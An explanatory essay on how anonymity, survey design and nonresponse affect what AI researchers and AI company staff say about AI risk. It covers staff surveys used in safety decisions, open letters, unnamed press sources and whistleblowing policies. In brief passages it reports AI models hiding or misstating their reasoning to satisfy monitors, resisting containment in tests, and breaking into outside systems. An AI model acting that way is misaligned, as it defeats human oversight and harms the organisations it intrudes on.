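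The format of an answer can have a larger effect. In another part of the survey, respondents supposed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among several possible long-run outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%, even though that category is broader than extinction. People dividing up 100% also have to consider good outcomes, which may be why they assign less to the worst one.

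Answers about dates were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, respondents' forecast was 17 years. When they instead specified the years and asked for probabilities, the corresponding estimate was 34 years. They also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which showing college graduates examples of very unlikely events lowered their estimates of the risk from AI by a factor of almost a million.

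If attaching names to answers shifted AI researchers' responses by as much as publicity shifted those of Braghieri's students (0.13 to 0.24 standard deviations), the mean answer to AI Impacts' first extinction question would move by roughly 3 to 5.5 percentage points, since the standard deviation of those answers was 23 points. That is about as large as the shift Grace and colleagues got by naming a different cause, and smaller than the seven-point gap between 9% and 16.2%. The comparison is only illustrative, because an estimate of extinction risk isn't much like an opinion on campus politics.

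Comparing a named survey with an anonymous one can mislead unless the questions match exactly. Clarke and colleagues asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, while Bensinger asked only about those caused by systems that don't do what people intended. Clarke and colleagues' respondents should therefore have given higher numbers, but their median was 10%, a third of the median in Bensinger's survey. In the Forum discussion, Bensinger pointed out that Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal. His own survey had asked for a number without listing options.

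One of the people who ran the 2020 survey offered other explanations. Bensinger's phrase about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely than a catastrophe. MIRI staff were also about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, and about 2% in the other. People who knew that Bensinger considered the risk high may also have wanted to agree with him, which would distort answers in the opposite direction from the usual reputational pressure. Removing names from the published results would not prevent that, because Bensinger still saw the names.

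AI Impacts could measure the effect of naming respondents much as it measured the effect of wording. It could ask everyone the same question and tell a random half that their answer might appear beside their name. With 2,778 replies, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 points, small enough to detect a three-point shift. The researchers would need to wait until people had agreed to take part before telling them which half they were in, as the *BMJ* did in its 2010 experiment, because otherwise the two halves might attract different people. Some respondents would then drop out because they might be named, and the researchers would have to report how many.

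### The people who didn't reply

Even a perfectly candid survey describes only the people who answer it. Let r be the share of invited people who reply, s the share of them who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and u the same share among everyone who didn't reply. The share among all the people invited is

rs + (1 − r)u

In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of the researchers invited responded. Between 38 and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Nobody knows how the other 85% of those invited would have answered. If we round the share of respondents to half, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given 10% or more, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

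The width of this range is 1 − r, so it depends on the response rate and not on the number of replies. If AI Impacts had emailed ten times as many people and 15% had answered, the range would still run from 7.5% to 92.5%. The survey by Clarke and colleagues had only 75 participants but a response rate of 56%, so the same value of s gives a narrower range, from 28% to 72%. When fewer than half of those invited reply, the median for everyone invited could in principle be any number, because the people who didn't reply are a majority.

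It is implausible that u, the share among people who did not reply, is zero or 100%. If u is within ten points of s, the share among people who did reply, the share among everyone invited lies between 41.5 and 58.5%. If u is half of s, the share among everyone invited is about 29%. Both results depend on assumptions about u, and promising anonymity to the people who replied provides no evidence for those assumptions.

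AI Impacts took several steps to make the people who answered its survey more like those who didn't. Its emails described the survey vaguely, so that people who worry about AI would not be more likely than others to open it. In a pilot, it offered one group $50 and another nothing, then extended the offer to everybody after far more of the paid group replied. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much.

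Critics had also suggested that people who disliked questions about extinction might have quit partway through. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 95% of those who completed at least one question reached the final page. Even if everyone who left or skipped the second extinction question was less worried than everyone who stayed, the medians would still be 5%. This answers the criticism well, but only for people who started the survey. Applying the same worst-case reasoning to the 85% who never replied puts almost no limit on what the medians could be.

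Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%, about 34 points above the mean among AI researchers. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the surveys. The Harvard survey changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between them. But people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it.

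Whether stronger anonymity would persuade more AI researchers to reply depends on why they don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one researcher, Mitchell, who ignored AI Impacts' invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get fewer emails, and people keen to make their voices heard. None of these reasons involves fear of being identified. Payment also raised the response rate in AI Impacts' pilot, as it did among the veterans in the experiment by Murdoch and colleagues, where greater privacy made no clear difference. Staff at AI companies may be different, since they have more reason to worry about being identified.

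Dietterich, another researcher quoted in the article, doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Some of the answers support his doubt. Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, or 7% of respondents, had given an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. If 7% of people answered the first extinction question at random, with an average of 50%, the mean of 16.2% would be about 2.5 points too high. The median would hardly change, which is a reason to trust it more than the mean. This survey can't show whether people would have been more careful if AI Impacts had published their names.

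### When the employer asks the questions

AI companies also survey their own staff, and sometimes use the answers to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 set a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to describe the main risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company used automated tests to show that models were below the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had already passed most of them. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model.

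Anthropic had included similar surveys in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. This time it deliberately surveyed people in a wider range of jobs, not only the heaviest users of its models. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the software and tools around it, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher.

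Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify, and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. The card then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

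The survey can't have been anonymous, because Anthropic knew which five people to contact. A different staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for the respondent's name in its first question. Giving a name probably matters less there, because Anthropic used that survey to study how its engineers work with AI, and few of them would hesitate to admit that they use Claude to fix errors in code. It is harder to tell an employer, shortly before a release, that its new model may have crossed a safety threshold.

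METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and that Anthropic had followed up only with survey respondents whose answers implied higher risk. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say.

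Following up only with people who gave one of the answers introduces an error even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose five of the 16 believe the model could replace a junior researcher, the other 11 don't, and a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. On average, 6.2 people will say yes, 2.2 of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those who said yes, it will correct those mistakes and report four, missing the one person who said no but should have said yes. Talking to all 16 would take longer but would catch mistakes in both directions.

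METR thought the answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 1% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months would tick the same box as someone who saw a 45% chance. If all 16 respondents had believed the chance was 40%, the company could have truthfully reported that nobody thought it likely. METR suggested letting people give any percentage, or adding an option for a chance below 1%.

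Staff may also have inferred from the survey's wording what answer the company expected. The title referred to the safety level in question, and according to the introduction, the answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table whose label mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". In the model from the first section, this lowers n, the expected answer. An anonymous form would make it easier to contradict the label, but the label could still influence people who had no firm opinion.

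Some of METR's doubts concerned accuracy, which anonymity would not improve. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. A range this wide suggests that at least some were guessing, though the model may have helped some of them that much more than others.

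Anthropic relied on its staff partly because, it argued, measuring a model's effect on real research could be quicker and eventually more accurate than building a fixed set of test tasks. People who use a model every day also notice weaknesses that a test can miss. The staff said, for example, that Opus 4.6 lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans. Anthropic admitted that the case for placing the model below the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model. It had promised to publish a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, regardless of what the survey found, and it did so. The company therefore had less to gain from a reassuring result.

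METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It thought the survey and the other evidence in Anthropic's report were not enough. METR was not entirely free to speak either, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of its review, though Anthropic removed nothing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view from outside. In the first part of a review of *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes", and in the second part said the release was correct but the company's process was breaking down.

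In its next staff survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people and this time published their answers without contacting anyone to clarify them. It suspected that following up would have lowered the numbers.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement for a junior researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
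| Neither | 11 | 13 |
| Followed up | The five who gave the first two answers | Nobody |
| Final figure in the card | 0 of 16 | 5 of 18 |

The original answers were almost the same, at five of 16 and five of 18. The final figures make it look as though the staff had become much more impressed by the company's models, but that apparent rise comes entirely from the decision not to follow up.

Anthropic wrote that the new survey results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for a junior researcher. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that the company should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being one. Five of the 18 respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, so the results were consistent with either conclusion.

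By then the survey mattered less, because Anthropic had changed the threshold. To meet the new one, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic based its decision mainly on its own daily use of the model. The official responsible for the policy made the judgement after talking to employees and watching how they worked. This approach avoids the problems METR raised with the form, but staff who talk to that official are not anonymous, and nobody outside the company can count how many disagreed.

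## What do AI company employees say publicly with and without their names?

Since 2024, AI company employees have published several open letters about AI. Most let signatories appear either by name or as "Anonymous" beside their employer's name. Outsiders can count how many people chose each option, which they can't do for the conversations Anthropic relied on when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Some employees have also given reporters warnings anonymously, while others have published similar warnings under their own names, so readers can compare what the two groups said.

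### Four letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Seven signed by name and six anonymously.

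| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee who gave a name. All four people then working at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names. Employers' power over their staff could explain why fewer current employees gave their names, but with only 13 people, a difference this large between current and former employees would arise by chance about one time in ten.

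Former employees also had something to fear, because OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk shares worth nearly $2 million, or about 85% of his family's wealth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and would release most former staff from the promise. The two former employees who signed anonymously in June may not have trusted this, or may have worried about a new employer.

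In late November 2025, Amazon employees published a letter to their chief executive attacking the company's approach to AI. They accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals, cutting jobs to invest in AI and helping to build a surveillance state. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) described the signatories as unnamed, with jobs ranging from supermarket cashier to IT support technician.

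The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" followed in February 2026. In it, Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance within the United States or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported an early count of more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signatories anonymous.

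The organisers of the February letter said they verified signatures and had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Anonymous signatories were therefore verified without being publicly named, but they had to trust the organisers with whatever proof of employment they gave.

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the first day's signatures and comments. That copy lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

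| Letter | Signatures | Anonymous | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | AI companies to let staff criticise them and report risks anonymously |
| Amazon letter, November 2025 | Over 1,000 | All | Amazon to use clean energy, give staff a say over AI, and keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Over 450 | About half | Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands |
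| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 | 267 (24%) | The US government to help develop ways of slowing AI |

The July statement had the smallest share of anonymous signatories, and it was the only one of the four that contained no requests to the signatories' own employers. People may be more willing to give their names when they aren't criticising their employer.

However, the letters differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. Amazon had announced about 14,000 job cuts the month before its employees' letter, and a cashier is easier to replace than a chief scientist. The letter's organisers may also have decided to print no names, regardless of what each signatory would have chosen. The February signatories were opposing the Pentagon, which had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so they may have feared the government as well as their employers. By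 July, the break-in at Hugging Face had made concern about AI more respectable.

Comparing only Google's employees removes one of these differences. Suppose that 400 of the 450 signatories in February worked at Google and the other 50 at OpenAI, and that 225 of the 450 were anonymous. Then between 44% and 56% of Google's signatories were anonymous, depending on how many of OpenAI's were. In July, 35% of Google's signatories were anonymous. The fall in anonymity therefore isn't just a result of more signatures coming from other companies, though different people may have signed in July.

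### Did approval from the top make it safer to sign by name?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

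An Anthropic employee who signed the same statement as Amodei was hardly going against what their employer expected, so they had little to gain by hiding their name.

If this is why most people signed by name, anonymous signatures should have been more common at companies that hadn't endorsed the statement. The signatures in akrolsmir's copy divide as follows.

| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
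|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Google fits the explanation, because it had not joined the endorsements and its staff hid their names about twice as often as OpenAI's. Meta doesn't fit it. The Next Web noted that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet Meta's signatories were no more likely to be anonymous than OpenAI's. If they had hidden their names as often as Google's did, about 22 of Meta's 62 signatories would have been anonymous, twice the actual number. Perhaps people at Meta who were nervous about signing didn't sign at all.

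The timing also weakens the explanation. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the two companies endorsed the statement after it went online. Anyone who signed before the endorsements couldn't have relied on them, although they may have known that their bosses were signing.

Even if approval did make signing safer, the anonymous share wouldn't necessarily fall, because it depends on who is willing to sign at all as well as on how much they fear being named. Suppose 50 people would sign a letter by name and 50 anonymously. The company then endorses it, and 20 of the anonymous signatories switch to their real names. The endorsement also reassures 60 colleagues who had been unwilling to sign, and they sign anonymously. The letter now has 70 named and 90 anonymous signatories, so the anonymous share has risen from 50% to 56% even though everyone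 feels safer.

Most employees didn't sign the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Some people at Anthropic may have signed to please Amodei, but about nine in ten didn't sign even anonymously, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the statement.

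The anonymous option added at most 267 signatures to the statement, a 31% increase over the named signatures alone. It probably added fewer, because some anonymous signatories would have given their names if required. A few of the people counted as named gave only one name, and one appears as "Roon", the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee. Roon had signed with a real name, but said the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

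### What signatories wrote in their own words

Everyone who signs a joint letter endorses the same text, so anonymity can increase the number of signatures but can't make the text more candid. The organisers also have to choose words many people will accept. Mowshowitz thought the July statement went about as far as it could without losing important signatories, and noted that it didn't spell out the danger of extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling". The 13 signatories of the 2024 letter had mentioned human extinction explicitly, but they needed far fewer people to agree.

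The signatories' private views weren't necessarily stronger than the text they signed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said he had talked to many of them and that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This account is second-hand, and Wildeford may have talked mainly to people involved in policy.

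Signatories could also add their own comments, and anonymity could affect what they wrote. Of the 867 named signatories, 65 (7.5%) added one, compared with five of the 267 anonymous signatories (1.9%). At the named signatories' rate, the anonymous ones would have left about 20 comments. Anonymous signatories get no credit for writing well and can't use their reputation to persuade readers, and some may have worried that their writing style or the details they mentioned would identify them.

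The five anonymous comments expressed no more alarm than the named ones. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that society wasn't prepared for AI, "and that terrifies me", and an OpenAI employee was concerned about the race between companies. But one of the two anonymous comments from Meta began with the view that claims about the most advanced models' security abilities were exaggerated, and a Google employee wanted more effort to understand AI "even if the risk is very low".

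Some of the harshest comments came from people who gave their names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Other named signatories expressed reservations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted".

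Named employees were therefore willing to disagree in public about how bad the situation was. This is some evidence that they weren't under strong pressure to give a particular answer. But only people who supported the statement could comment, and five anonymous comments are too few to compare reliably with the named ones.

The anonymous Anthropic employee also wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote under his own name that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was plausible within two years. Anyone who had read his comment would have learned little more from the anonymous one, though a named employee might hesitate to report what colleagues say in private.

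### What named employees said in September

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, had all signed the July statement by name without adding a comment, but all three went much further in September. When Coxon resigned, he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc explained that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

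Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". One might expect such a claim about colleagues to come from an unnamed source.

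Hubinger agreed with Coxon less closely than it may have seemed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which would mean within about four years. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, but his own estimate covered a full decade, more than twice as long.

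Three things could explain why they said so little in July and so much in September. They may have held back in July because the organisers needed only a signature. Events may have changed their minds, since Marks cited recent cases in which AI models from several developers hacked into real companies. Or Coxon's post may have made it easier for Hubinger and Marks to speak, as the first section suggested. None of these explanations involves anonymity, since all three used their names both times.

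Hubinger and Marks aren't typical employees, because warning about dangerous AI is close to their job and the chief executive of their company does it too. Coxon, by contrast, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and gave up his job. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, so the main difference in September was the size of the audience.

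Because Coxon spoke by name, others could examine his motives. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Readers of an article based on unnamed sources can't find out which sources own shares.

### What the unnamed sources added

Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for her November 2026 report on unreleased models. They said many staff no longer believed that their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. They also said the models were hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profit first.

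The unnamed sources' opinions were not much stronger than those staff had already expressed by name. Hubinger had written in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Coxon had called both companies irresponsible. Some unnamed sources wanted companies to stop training new models entirely, but Micah Carroll of OpenAI had written beside his July signature that the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development".

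The claims about unreleased models added more, because staff who give their names often can't reveal such things. Signatories of the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Resigning doesn't end these agreements, so a former employee can still be sued for revealing how a model behaved in a test. Kokotajlo refused to sign anything new when he left OpenAI, but said he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

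Anonymity gives some protection against both. This may be why Coxon's accusations mostly concerned the companies' attitudes and what their staff believed, while the unnamed sources in November described how particular models behaved. But those sources didn't give the models' names, the dates of tests or the number of times a model hid its reasoning, so an outsider would find it hard to check their descriptions. Sources may leave out such details because only a few colleagues know them, and including them could reveal who spoke.

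Mills's sources included people inside and outside the two companies. An outsider who is "familiar with" an internal debate may have heard about it from an employee, possibly one who had also spoken to Mills. If so, the two sources could both be giving one person's account.

### AIWI's named and anonymous cases

One report can't show what unnamed sources usually reveal. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* introduces AIWI's collection of 22 cases of people raising concerns about AI and technology companies, six of them named and 16 anonymous. AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading companies and found more than 70, then concentrated on those that concerned AI safety or the companies building the most advanced models. It says it will publish more. It asked the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment on the case studies, and some of the whistleblowers didn't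 reply.

AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 for *Anonymous Sources* and judged that 16 of them related to AI safety. It concluded that there were more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named cases it had documented in nearly a decade.

This doesn't show that insiders have become more likely to hide their names. AIWI's six named cases are mostly about individuals, such as Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. Its anonymous cases are mostly news stories, and a newspaper can publish several in a year about the same company. AIWI also hasn't published most of the cases it found, and the comparison could look quite different if named cases outnumber anonymous ones among them.

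Some of the 16 cases drew on sources other than unnamed employees of AI companies. Three relied at least partly on government sources, including nearly 20 people who knew about the use of xAI's Grok model to monitor federal workers. One, about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups, included named leaders of those groups and Joshua Achiam, who criticised the subpoenas publicly while working at OpenAI. Another drew on more than 250 interviews for a book, some with named people. AIWI says that six of the cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, but its list has seven about OpenAI and six about xAI, so its totals are best treated as approximate.

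In most of the anonymous cases, people disclosed facts about what a company had done. Eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Former employees of xAI and its sister company X described a safety team that had two or three people for most of 2025. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about users' requests for sexual images of children.

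One source is sometimes enough. Reuters relied on a single Meta employee for its report on an internal document of about 200 pages that permitted the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. The document could be checked without knowing who had supplied it, so the employee's opinion of Meta didn't matter.

Named people have also disclosed facts, and some have risked their money or careers to do so. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped reveal its terms. Most people who had signed could not admit that the agreement existed, and he could speak about it only because he had been willing to lose his shares. Krupski won two legal cases after reporting his concerns at Tesla, but AIWI says he still can't find work. Others fared better. Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research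 team. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter by name after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. All three also signed the July 2026 statement by name.

Those careers don't show that signing by name is safe, because people who expected to suffer for it probably signed anonymously or not at all. Nobody knows whether the six anonymous signatories from 2024 would have done as well if they had used their names.

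AIWI also reports that all six named cases led to some change or increased scrutiny at the company. But it collected cases that had become public, so it would have missed an employee who gave their name, raised a concern and was ignored. It would also have missed some anonymous cases, because reporters usually don't publish stories they find dull or unconvincing.

### How sources and reporters find each other

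Axios ended its story on the February 2026 letter by inviting people at AI laboratories to message either of two reporters. One was Madison Mills, who later wrote the November report on unreleased models. Satisfied employees have little reason to respond, and reporters choose which responses to use. The resulting bias resembles the nonresponse bias in the AI Impacts survey, except that readers don't know how many people the reporter approached or how many declined.

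The number of sources is therefore weak evidence of how common an opinion is. By Trask's count, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July. If 1% believed their company's newest models were too dangerous to release, that would be about 160 people, several times as many as Mills needed for her report. Her sources may well be right that "many" of their colleagues share this belief, but we can't tell from two dozen interviews whether 1% or 50% do.

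Anonymous accounts in the press are more useful for learning about events than for measuring opinion, if the reporter has checked them. One employee's account can establish that a model hid its reasoning in a test, but finding out what employees in general think about the model's safety requires a representative sample.

An employee who talks to a reporter might want to warn the public, stop a release, damage an executive or win an argument with another team. Someone with shares in the company might want readers to think its secret models are extraordinarily powerful. Any of these people could describe a model as too dangerous to release, and a reader who doesn't know who the source is can't tell which motive is behind the claim. Named signatories attract suspicion too. Critics of the July statement said the companies were trying to keep out competitors, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft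 executive, objected that they "could just stop".

The companies' replies sometimes help establish what is true. Amazon told Paoli that the claim about its climate commitments was "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. Readers could check those investments, as well as Paoli's figure of a 6% rise in the company's emissions the previous year.

In the November replies that Mills reported, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that they had unreleased models they were struggling to make safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies make the sources' account more believable, but they are weaker support than Meta's confirmation of its document, because Meta had admitted something embarrassing.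 An AI company may not mind readers believing that its unreleased models are too powerful to sell.

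## What anonymous reporting channels do AI insiders have, and do they use them?

OpenAI lists leaks to the media among its examples of employee misconduct, so any of its staff who talked to Mills without permission risked their jobs. They also had other ways to raise a concern. Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco discovers that colleagues cut short a safety test before releasing a model. She can tell her manager, use the company's hotline, try to reach the board, report to a government or consult an outside adviser. Her choice determines who learns her name and which rules protect her.

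### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI's January 2026 *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them often takes a lot of background knowledge. An employee who goes to her manager isn't anonymous, and because the manager should pass on anything serious, others may learn her name too. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that such a promise generally doesn't give American employees a right they can enforce in court.

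She can instead use the Integrity Line, a hotline run by OpenAI's Compliance team. OpenAI introduced it in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), a month before the terms of its exit agreements became public. The company says it can't identify anonymous reporters from metadata, the technical details attached to a message. The team can also use the hotline to ask her questions without learning who she is. The researchers in Seattle had no way to question the people who anonymously reported medical errors to them.

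The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies her report. If it concerns misconduct, Compliance aims to acknowledge it within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and she should normally hear back within 30 days. If it is an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the company made a legitimate business decision, or they may take the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell her when the review is finished, but sets no deadline for it.

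The shortened test could be an AI safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI's examples of AI safety concerns include failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, but it counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. The engineer may know that the test ended early without knowing whether anyone meant to break a rule.

The policy also gives her no direct route to the board, since Compliance decides whether the committee hears about her concern. OpenAI had said staff could report to a board member or committee when it answered an earlier questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

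Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had other policies for other kinds of wrongdoing but had not published them. Staff can report anonymously through a system called NAVEX, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

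This arrangement could be awkward for an employee who thought Anthropic had underestimated Claude Mythos Preview. The official responsible for the scaling policy made Anthropic's judgement about the model and might also receive the employee's report, unless the employee framed it as a complaint about that official.

AIWI considered OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. It runs to 13 pages, compared with three in 2024, and fully or partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. However, OpenAI's promise to get reporters' consent before revealing their identity to anyone beyond authorised staff appears only in an appendix for the European Union. In the rest of the policy, OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need to know it, and the company decides who they are.

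### What California requires

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to let certain employees report anonymously within the company. These employees can report if they believe in good faith that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

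Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which CounselStack reproduces, also requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An anonymous reporter can get these only through a channel like the Integrity Line, which lets both sides exchange messages. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights in writing every year and make sure they acknowledge the notice.

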